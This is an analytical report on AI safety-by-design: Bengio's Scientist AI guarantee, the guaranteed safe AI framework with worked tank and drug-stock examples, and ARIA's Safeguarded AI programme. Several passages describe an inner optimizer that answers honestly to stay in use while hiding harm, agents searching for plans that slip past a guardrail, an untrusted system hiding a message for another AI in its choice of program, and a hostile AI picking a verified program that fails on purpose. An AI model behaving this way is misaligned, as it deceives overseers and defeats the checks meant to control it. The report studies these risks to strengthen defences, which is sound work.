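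But that number is tiny almost entirely because it assumes that errors are independent. Neural networks are useful because they treat similar inputs alike, so their errors on similar inputs tend to occur together, as the self-driving car's sensors failed together in fog. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 mistakes flattery for support. It might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, in which case R_shell would be at least 10^−3.

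Appendix B of the paper gives a more careful version of the argument. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors form a vector that points in a random direction, in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries are critical for safety. On average, these queries account for 1% of the total squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 2%, the formula's upper bound on the share of Predictors that are dangerous is about 10^−850. But if the errors move together in groups of 1,000, there are only 1,000 independent directions, and the upper bound rises to 14%.

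Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. The number of independent directions in a real network has to be measured, and nobody has yet done this for a Scientist AI Predictor.

### How much of the result is proved

The proof establishes the inequality if some finite C_bad exists, but it does not show how large C_bad is, and almost all the safety depends on that size. Consequence-invariance, which the proof does not use, is supposed to keep C_bad small, because training without a signal about consequences does not directly favor dangerous Predictors.

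Appendix B lists the features that training can respond to within a band, such as gradients, remaining errors, the curvature of the loss and the internal state of the training algorithm. Suppose that dangerous Predictors are ten times as common among networks with a certain pattern of gradients as in the band as a whole. If training favours that pattern, it can raise the dangerous share by up to a factor of ten. The appendix proves that if training responds only to the listed features, it cannot raise the share by more than the largest such factor. This follows from the definitions, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, and again does not require consequence-invariance.

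The size of the largest factor is therefore a conjecture. Bengio and colleagues expect its logarithm to grow no faster than the number of errors that must line up, while rarity grows with the far larger number of possible queries. In the example with a million queries, the dangerous share is 10^−850, or about e^−1,957. If each of 10,000 critical errors added just 0.2 to the factor's logarithm, the factor would cancel that rarity. More independent directions would restore the margin, so rarity could still outweigh the factor, but the appendix does not establish that it does.

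Emergent misalignment, such as the harmful answers that follow training on insecure code, is some evidence that training can produce correlated errors without any reward. The models in those experiments had already learned to imitate people, which the Predictor is supposed to avoid. But the example still weakens the general argument that harmful behaviour is unlikely to spread across many queries without a signal about consequences.

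The theorem also requires its target, the exact posterior used behind the guardrail, to be safe over a whole deployment. If using that posterior would cause too much harm, Predictors close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1. Developers would have to check or assume this safety condition for each harm and each use.

With that condition, the paper gives a simpler fallback argument that does not involve C_bad. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, its guarded behaviour becomes as safe as the posterior's. This holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, whereas the theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that developers would use.

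So the proved part splits one unknown probability into two unknown factors, which is useful because researchers can study them separately. They could train many small Predictors, search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, and test whether gradients or curvature identify them. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim, since it takes about three trillion clean samples to show with 95% confidence that a share is below one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches can refute the claim but cannot certify it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

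### A goal-seeking process inside the network

Training for accurate prediction might produce a network that contains a process with its own goal (an inner optimizer). This process could answer ordinary questions correctly to keep the Predictor in use, and underestimate harm only when doing so helped it reach its goal. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out, but two copies of the process could still act consistently because they would have the same goal.

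Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on where dangerous errors come from. An inner optimizer or an ordinary defect can cause such an error only by making the Predictor deviate from the posterior on the relevant safety questions. The training objective penalises those deviations, and nothing rewards an inner optimizer for succeeding. People could also find its plans if they appeared in the Explainer's written reasons.

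The reply is a correct reading of the theorem, but the inner optimizer is then a reason to doubt that R_shell and C_bad are small. A single process with a goal could produce thousands of matching errors at once. A good Predictor must also be able to model how people plan, so it may already have most of the machinery such a process needs. The twin programs discussed earlier, which predict people well until some event and then seek reward, show that a switch to other behaviour can require little extra description.

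The penalty might also be very small. The design requires safety questions to make up a substantial share of training, but the decisive ones could be rare among them. If only one in a billion training queries were decisive, large errors on those queries would barely change the average loss. Training on more varied safety questions would help if developers could anticipate the situations that mattered.

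None of this makes an inner optimizer likely. Removing rewards for outcomes takes away one strong reason for one to develop, which is an advantage over present training. But the theorem is not independent evidence that an inner optimizer will be absent, because assuming a small C_bad already means assuming that training rarely produces one.

### Harms the theorem does not cover

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a criticism of the 2025 design, describes a case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the system might return a plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. The Predictor in the 2026 design only gives probabilities, so something else would have to write the plan, and the guardrail would check it before release. But if the guardrail missed the danger, a single answer could be enough to cause harm.

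The theorem gives little protection when a single wrong judgement can cause the harm, because its argument for a small R_shell assumes that harm requires many errors to coincide. If 1% of Predictors make that judgement, R_shell is about 0.01, and a C_bad of 100 makes the bound uninformative. An answer containing instructions for making a pathogen could be such a case. For these harms, developers would have to rely on the guardrail's accuracy and a low threshold.

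The prior can also be wrong without excluding the truth. In the early 1930s, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, and scientists did not recognise the threat to the ozone layer until the 1970s. A perfect posterior based on the evidence available in 1930 would probably have treated that threat as very unlikely. A Predictor that matched this posterior would not have counted as dangerous, because danger in the theorem is measured by the posterior.

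Human experts made the same mistake, so it is not unique to Scientist AI. The 2024 rule, which uses the theory that assigns the highest probability to harm, might do better, but it would block many harmless products. The 2026 guardrail instead uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories. A small chance of catastrophe still raises that average, but it isn't enough to block a product unless developers set the threshold very low.

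Someone could also choose a prior or data that made the posterior itself lead to harmful outcomes. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult, especially with contextualized data, but they exclude this case from their analysis. Their argument is stronger for the case where the posterior explains the data by positing a hidden malicious agent. An honest posterior would then also predict the harm this agent would do, so the guardrail would block more answers.

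People can misuse even a perfectly honest Predictor. The guardrail should make it refuse to help build a bomb, but whoever controls the system can remove the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers only what an AI does of its own accord. He now thinks people using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter. He therefore wants international agreements on who controls advanced AI, as well as technical safeguards.

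### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Turning a good predictor into an agent takes little work. Suppose a salesman writes a program that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each of 1,000 possible emails is to persuade a customer, then sends the one with the highest probability. The Predictor has no goal, but the Predictor and the program together do. If the program repeats this after every reply, the combined system is an agent.

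Critics once raised this as a problem for Bengio's plan, and he now intends to build the agent himself, partly because companies want agents and partly because a scientist needs experiments. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that correlations alone cannot reveal causes, so a system that never acts will fall behind those that do. A commenter replied that an AI can often infer causes from the order of events and from the causal claims people make. The Predictor could also learn from records of other people's experiments. To choose new experiments, Bengio would ask it which one is likely to reduce uncertainty most, and use the guardrail to reject harmful options.

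The 2026 design already allows the surrounding code to search databases or run programs, but only to help the Predictor answer the current query more accurately. The Predictor receives the results as information for that query, and training must not reward it for the effects of its tool use. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of full agents out of the paper.

An agent poses a problem that a question-answering system largely avoids, because the agent searches for actions that pass the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considers 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. It may find them faster if reinforcement learning also teaches it which plans the guardrail rejected. Bengio compares this to a jailbreak and told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is hopeless because no guardrail is perfect.

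He therefore plans to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network given different queries. The policy, which chooses actions, would use the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The guardrail would use the probability of harm. Training would avoid optimising the policy heavily where the guardrail's estimate is uncertain.

The network would also estimate how uncertain its own answers are. If it estimated an action's risk at 1%, with a range of up to 8%, a guardrail with a 5% limit would reject the action. This should stop many attempts to exploit the network's errors, but not those where its uncertainty estimates are wrong. Bengio says he has a method for training these estimates, and that the mathematical guarantee does not formally depend on them.

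Bengio expects the same kind of mathematics to show that such an agent has an exponentially small probability of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. The 2026 theorem does not prove this. It requires that training never select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, but a policy is useful because it selects actions for their consequences. Bengio proposes to train a network on recorded actions and results, including those of other agents, and then ask it which action would work. He and his colleagues warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would reintroduce selection for consequences. A theorem for the agent would have to show that training the policy does not indirectly reintroduce it too.

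LawZero described agentic extensions as current research in July 2026, and it plans to build the guardrail first. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the system it checks because it specialises in predicting harm, but he thinks the agent would have to be about as large as the leading models. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero will spend part of that C$300 million on computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

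## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

The theorem for Scientist AI depends on what training does inside a network, which nobody has measured. Guaranteed safe AI puts the guarantee outside the network, so that a system acts only when there is a proof that its actions are acceptable. Bengio co-wrote the framework paper of May 2024 with 16 others, including David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Four of them had found at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety that their research plans were similar. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches, each with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

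### A water tank

Suppose a computer controls the valve that lets water into a storage tank. The world model includes these assumptions:

- In any hour, the chance of a surge in the supply is at most 3%.
- When the controller orders the valve to close during a surge, the valve jams at most once in 1,000 times.
- The level sensor is always accurate to within 2 cm.

The specification is that the chance of an overflow within a year must be at most 1%. The verifier checks a proof that the controller's program always orders the valve to close in time. If it does, the tank can overflow only when the valve jams during a surge, so the hourly risk is at most

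0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000

A year has 8,760 hours. The chance of an overflow in at least one of them can't exceed the sum of the hourly bounds, whether or not the hours are independent:

8,760 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.26

The yearly bound is about 26%, so the controller fails. A 1% yearly limit needs an hourly bound of 0.01/8,760, or about 1.1 in a million. The designers could add a second valve to the same pipe, though ice might jam both at once. If the second jams in at most 3% of the cases where the first has jammed, the hourly bound drops to 0.9 in a million and the yearly bound to 0.79%, which is within the limit.

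The main advantage of verifying the controller for a week at a time is that people can correct the world model between weeks. The shorter period does not itself improve the original bound, which adds up to 0.5% over the 168 hours of one week and still reaches 26% over 52 weeks.

### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues call the system's rule for choosing actions a policy, π. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. They define the other parts as functions:

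- The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- The specification ψ(π, m) gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
- The verifier V(π, m) calculates or estimates that value, and may return a range.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies within a permissible set. For the tank, ψ could be the lowest probability the world model allows for a year without an overflow, and the permissible values would run from 0.99 to 1. The verifier returns a range of 0.737 to 1 with one valve, which is too wide, and 0.992 to 1 with two, which qualifies.

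The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

A guarantee can allow some risk of failure, as the tank's 1% limit shows. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the critic Andrew Dickson describes the framework's supporters as hoping to prove failure rates of 0% for complex software in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the specification may contain probabilities of harm. This is true of the framework paper, although some of the researchers who wrote it have made stronger claims elsewhere.

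### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give if it worked. Each part has its own scale, so level 4 for a world model isn't equivalent to level 4 for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
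| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
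| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would eventually cover every input |
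| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A system can mix levels. A self-driving car might have a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but their definition also allows estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing power. Nora Ammann, a co-author, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can rely on such an estimate at any given moment, because the calculation may not yet have found an important possibility. These estimates therefore offer much weaker assurance than the tank's 0.79%.

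### How uncertainty enters the guarantee

The world model returns a set of probability distributions because some uncertainties can't be given a single probability. An engineer may have good records of how often valves jam, but no sensible figure for whether a maintenance worker will turn a hand valve next Tuesday. If a surge is assumed to have at most a 3% chance, the set includes every probability from 0 to 3%, and the proof has to hold for the worst of them. For the worker, the model can list the possible actions without probabilities, and the proof has to hold for each one.

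Ammann calls a model that is vague in this way a sound overapproximation. It must include everything that can happen, and it may include things that never do. If the model allows the sensor to show any reading at any time, no controller that relies on the sensor alone will pass, and the designers would have to add a part such as a mechanical float that shuts off the water. But the more a model allows, the fewer useful systems pass. For example, if the model allows every part of the tank to fail at any moment, only a tank with no water supply will pass.

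The tank's world model goes wrong in the opposite direction, because it assumes the sensor never sticks. Suppose the real sensor has a 10% chance each year of freezing at a normal reading, and nobody notices for 100 hours. If surges arrive independently at the full 3% an hour, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The second valve doesn't help, because the controller never orders either valve to close. The tank then has roughly a 9.5% chance of overflowing in a year, twelve times the proved bound, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

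The framework paper has a simple rule for errors like this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved to meet its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a million per hour, (1 − ε)^8,760 is about 0.991. Errors in the model could then add 0.9 percentage points to the two-valve bound of 0.79%, taking the total above the 1% limit. Staying within the limit requires an ε of at most about one in 4 million per hour, or one failure of the model in 470 years. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 1,400 years of records with no such failure. A company with thousands of similar tanks might have those records, but nobody has them for a new kind of AI system.

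In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must now show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that a world model may be easier to understand than the system it is used to check, just as the rules of a game are simpler than good play. That reply is fair for games and tanks, but less convincing where the world is more complicated than the AI system.

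Developers also cannot judge a world model only by how often its predictions are right. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that safety does not follow from predictive accuracy. The tank's model would predict the water level very well in almost every hour of the year but miss the hours that cause the flood.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a simple backup if observations stop matching the world model. For example, if water is flowing in and the reading hasn't changed for ten minutes, something is wrong. In a reply to Ammann's article, a critic called such monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, so developers have good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Monitoring still has to detect the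 error while there is time to act.

### Where a neural network can sit

A valid proof holds no matter what produced it, so a language model could choose each valve setting, write the controller's program or search for the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People have to trust those lines and the computer that runs them, but they do not have to trust the language model or understand its proof, because a faulty proof fails the check and only wastes time.

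Proving something about the network itself is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Tools can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he argues that the conclusions are then irrelevant to the real network. So if a network runs the tank, it is easier to check its actions one at a time.

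Ammann describes a way to do this that pairs an advanced controller with a simple one that people trust. Suppose the water rises by at most 1 cm a minute, the valve takes ten minutes to close, and the network picks a new setting every five minutes. The checker lets the network choose the setting as long as the sensor shows at least 17 cm of space below the rim. If the sensor shows less, the simple controller takes over. The 17 cm allows for a 5 cm rise before the network's next choice, a 10 cm rise while the simple controller closes the valve, and 2 cm of sensor error. The check requires no knowledge of the network and never has to look more than 15 minutes ahead.

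An untrusted system could still misuse its freedom to choose among acceptable answers. If 1,024 different programs would pass the check, the system can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of program, perhaps for another AI system to read. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this requirement is too strict, developers could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

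When a network writes the world model, however, its mistakes become assumptions of the proof. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested 410 world models that language models wrote on their first attempt. Of the 135 models of games, 134 passed mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. On average, they scored 0.366 for matching the reference's structure, where 1 is a perfect match. The language models added things that weren't in the games, such as an extra level of bidding, while in open-ended situations they mostly left things out, such as a person with a stake in the result.

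A model that differs from the reference might still lead to the right safety decision, and the researchers have not yet compared the models by their full behaviour. The models were also first drafts that no expert had corrected. But the result shows that code can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a full expert audit at level 3, and this result suggests the audit would find many mistakes.

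Errors in a world model also matter more when an untrusted AI chooses the design. Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, argued in the comments on Dickson's article that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that an AI could prove that its own designs follow the same rules. His argument has historical support. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% a decade. A commenter replied that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule.

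Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attacker. The commenter's point also affects the rule about ε. An ordinary tank controller encounters a stuck sensor by chance, but a hostile AI could search the thousands of programs that pass for one that causes a flood exactly when the sensor sticks. The bound on ε would then have to hold for the worst program the AI could find, and records from ordinary tanks provide little evidence about that.

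### Biology and people

Dickson's main objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. His example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that a given sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map that Google scientists made of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

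One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one, which the commenter described as machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The framework paper gives that example, but it also makes the stronger proposal Dickson attacked, an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound.

Ammann answers that a proof of safety doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and check whether it could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the test overapproximates which viruses can infect people, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

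This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, though she admits it is beyond current abilities. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verifying DNA as safe would take quantum chemistry and about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test also covers only one kind of harm. A virus that destroys wheat would pass it, and Dickson mentions another gap, DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

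Omohundro would avoid the biology by building a machine that makes only sequences a regulator has approved and cryptographically signed. The proof would show that nobody can make the machine accept an unsigned sequence. That looks far more achievable, but the guarantee would cover only the signature check, and the regulator's experts would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

People are harder to model than viruses, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They would therefore list possible behaviours instead of predicting them. This works for a pedestrian, whose running speed is limited, but not for conversation, because a person might do almost anything after reading a message, and a verifier that had to consider every reaction would approve almost no messages. Another commenter asked Ammann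 how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

She largely concedes the point in her article. She does not consider the framework promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood systems without chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to add up to a broad one. For AI systems too dangerous to talk to directly, she wants containment that still lets people extract useful, checkable answers. A language model contained this way could keep its pretraining, but people could not use it for open-ended conversation, which is what they mostly use language models for.

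The framework paper's more ambitious reply is that an AI able to reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models are too. But the AI's model could be inside a network that nobody can interpret. A guarantee also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities. It describes world models with formal guarantees, from causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, as still hard to build.

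### Can anyone define harm?

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to specify which outcomes are acceptable. A controller that always keeps the tank's valve shut satisfies the overflow limit but leaves the town without water, so the specification also needs a minimum level. Engineers can probably list everything that matters for a tank, but for an AI assistant they would need something closer to a general definition of harm.

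Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI that schedules shifts cuts a worker's hours. The new schedule has a utility of 0.6 for her, and another would have given her 0.8. The AI has harmed her if the default is last year's hours, with a utility of 0.7, but not if the default is the minimum in her contract, with a utility of 0.5. The formula handles causation well, but the worker and her employer would disagree about the default, and they couldn't use the formula to settle that. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world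 model.

A specification based on something easier to measure, such as the number of injuries reported at a factory, could be exploited in the same way as a flawed reward. The framework paper warns that a specification may have to be very accurate to prevent this.

Bengio now makes this objection himself. He told 80,000 Hours that the main approaches to safety by design need a formula that gives 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and that writing one is "essentially impossible" where humans and society are involved. For their guardrail, Bengio and colleagues use ordinary-language descriptions of harm, which are roughly a level 2 specification on the framework's scale.

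Ammann replies that a specification can be much narrower than human values. It can forbid certain states of a particular system and leave performance goals to a separate requirement. AI tools could also look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising cases that it allows. Outsiders can inspect a written specification and object to it, which is harder to do with the principles a language model has absorbed in training.

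Both are right, but about different kinds of system. A specification can forbid flooding without a theory of harm, and a proof about flooding is better evidence than a neural network's estimate. A general assistant can hurt people in ways that no list will cover. Bengio's approach at least makes it possible to ask whether an action would be harmful, but no checker can prove the answer correct. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. The paper reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which makes them at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

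A result like that is about the hardest cases. Omohundro makes a similar point about the theorem that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. He says engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design theirs to be verifiable. This answers the worry about computation better than the worry about meaning, since a program that is easy to verify may still have the wrong specification.

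### From software to machines

Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. Dickson points out that they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

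Hardware can also undermine a proof about software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their components. They suggest building systems from simple sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof based on physics, and that respond to tampering by revealing it or erasing their secret keys. Dickson asks how, even then, a buyer could know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device. That still requires trust in the factory that made the device, or inspections of it, which Dickson expects to be intensive and continuous.

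Other people's systems are a further problem. A programmer in the same discussion was confident that one can prove a program does what its author wants, but thought it hopeless to prove that the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. That proof would need a model of every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered flaws.

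The discussion also covered the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro asked why the backup generator had not powered the propulsion, and why no anchor dropped automatically. A commenter answered that a provably safe design is only the first step, because managers can still cut safety features, shipyards can skimp on construction, and crews can ignore the manual. Omohundro agreed that this is true today, but hopes that robots will eventually do most of the physical work under rules that software can check. He aims to bound how often physical failures happen, limit their damage and make them hard for an adversary to trigger, but does not claim that proofs can prevent them.

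### Cost

Formal verification has always needed a lot of expert labour, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall because a world model and a specification can be reused. Once engineers have modelled the tank, they can check next year's controller against the same model, whereas thorough testing would have to start over. This saving depends on the surroundings staying much the same, since a new pump or a new kind of sensor would require more modelling.

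Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will keep using unverified networks for those tasks, and somebody will still have to make them safe. Checking a network's actions from outside avoids part of this problem, because the network keeps its abilities. But the check has to finish before the action is due, and the system can't take a useful action that nobody can prove safe.

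Much therefore depends on how far AI can take over the work. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with modelling and specification. He thought only a superintelligent system could help with those, so the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models much sooner, with human experts correcting the drafts. The 2026 study of world models supports both views in part, since language models can already write a draft in working code, but most of the drafts describe a different game from the one they were meant to model.

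## Attempts to build guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched a programme to build guaranteed safe AI. David Dalrymple, lead author of the framework paper, was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled the part meant to train verifiable AI systems and shifted the programme's focus from power grids and supply chains to proving that software is secure.

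### The gatekeeper plan

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to fine-tune several copies of a pretrained frontier model, each for a different job. Some copies would talk to experts, read scientific papers and draft the world model and the specification. People would review every change to these drafts as programmers review code. Another copy would search for proofs. A training process similar to reinforcement learning would turn a further copy into a controller that is easy to verify. Any case the verifier found where the controller broke the specification could be used in further training. The controller would go into use only after a simple checker accepted a proof that the risk was low enough.

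Dalrymple wanted the drafting models to be only about as capable as people, but he allowed the models that search for proofs to be far more capable. This makes sense because a false proof fails the check, while human reviewers might miss a subtle error in a world model.

One specification in the plan requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If "nothing" means leaving a power grid without a controller, a poor controller could pass, because harm to the many people a blackout would have hurt anyway wouldn't count. Engineers would probably have to compare the controller with the grid's present control system instead.

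ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple hoped to show, in at least one narrow field, that a guaranteed system could outperform existing operations and be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. Candidate fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile networks. He looked for problems that scientists already understand but where companies hold back from automation because they don't trust it.

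He also wanted rival powers to agree to use frontier AI only inside guaranteed safe systems. On his model of the incentives, they could agree to this if such systems could protect humanity from rogue AIs within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn.

### How a certificate bounds risk

ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* projects includes 22 on the underlying theory. One, at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, which can bound the risk from a controller without simulating every possible future.

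Suppose a controller orders a drug for a hospital so that each day the stock rises by one box with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3. Give a stock of s boxes the score (1/2)^s, which is 1 when the drug runs out. An extra box halves the score and a lost box doubles it, so tomorrow's expected score is today's multiplied by

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1

If a score is never negative, is at least 1 at failure, and is never expected to rise before failure, the chance of ever failing is at most the starting score. With ten boxes, this upper bound is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

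For a real controller, finding a suitable score can be very hard, so researchers train neural networks to propose one. The checker only has to confirm that the score meets the conditions, which is much easier. The bound still depends on the 2/3 figure, which an epidemic could change within days.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for one organisation to do the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably fund none of the applicants. Frontier models were improving faster than he had predicted, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and spent the money on the tools instead.

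His reasoning is stronger for the work on code and proofs than for the work on controllers that are easy to verify. AI companies already train models to write code and proofs, so those abilities were likely to improve without ARIA. They have less reason to train easily verified controllers, and that was the part of the plan that would have changed the deployed AI itself.

Nine teams had started work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), but ARIA then dropped the planned second phase. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says the plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and that this assumption turned out to be false.

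Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director while he stays on as technical advisor, gives another reason in the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

The results from the applications are modest so far. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing products with industrial partners. This work is useful, but it has not yet produced a controller with a proved bound. ARIA changed direction before finding out whether a guaranteed AI system can run part of a grid better than existing methods, so its decision is not evidence that such a system can't.

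ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. ARIA chose cybersecurity because it considers the need urgent and expects quick results. Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start, because a proof about software needs a much smaller world model than a proof about a supply chain.

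### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple's 2024 plan described the usual ways of making pretrained models safer as unreliable, even in combination. He has since become much more optimistic about the models themselves. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a written conversation with Alfour, Dalrymple (under his online name, davidad) argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models came to grasp what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He says this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

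This is partly a return to davidad's earlier view. Until about 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected very intelligent minds to develop good values. The success of DeepMind's Go programs then convinced him that a system could be a brilliant strategist without any wisdom. In a second conversation, with Vals (*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*), he still uses AlphaZero, which learned entirely from games against itself, as an example of how to build an amoral optimiser.

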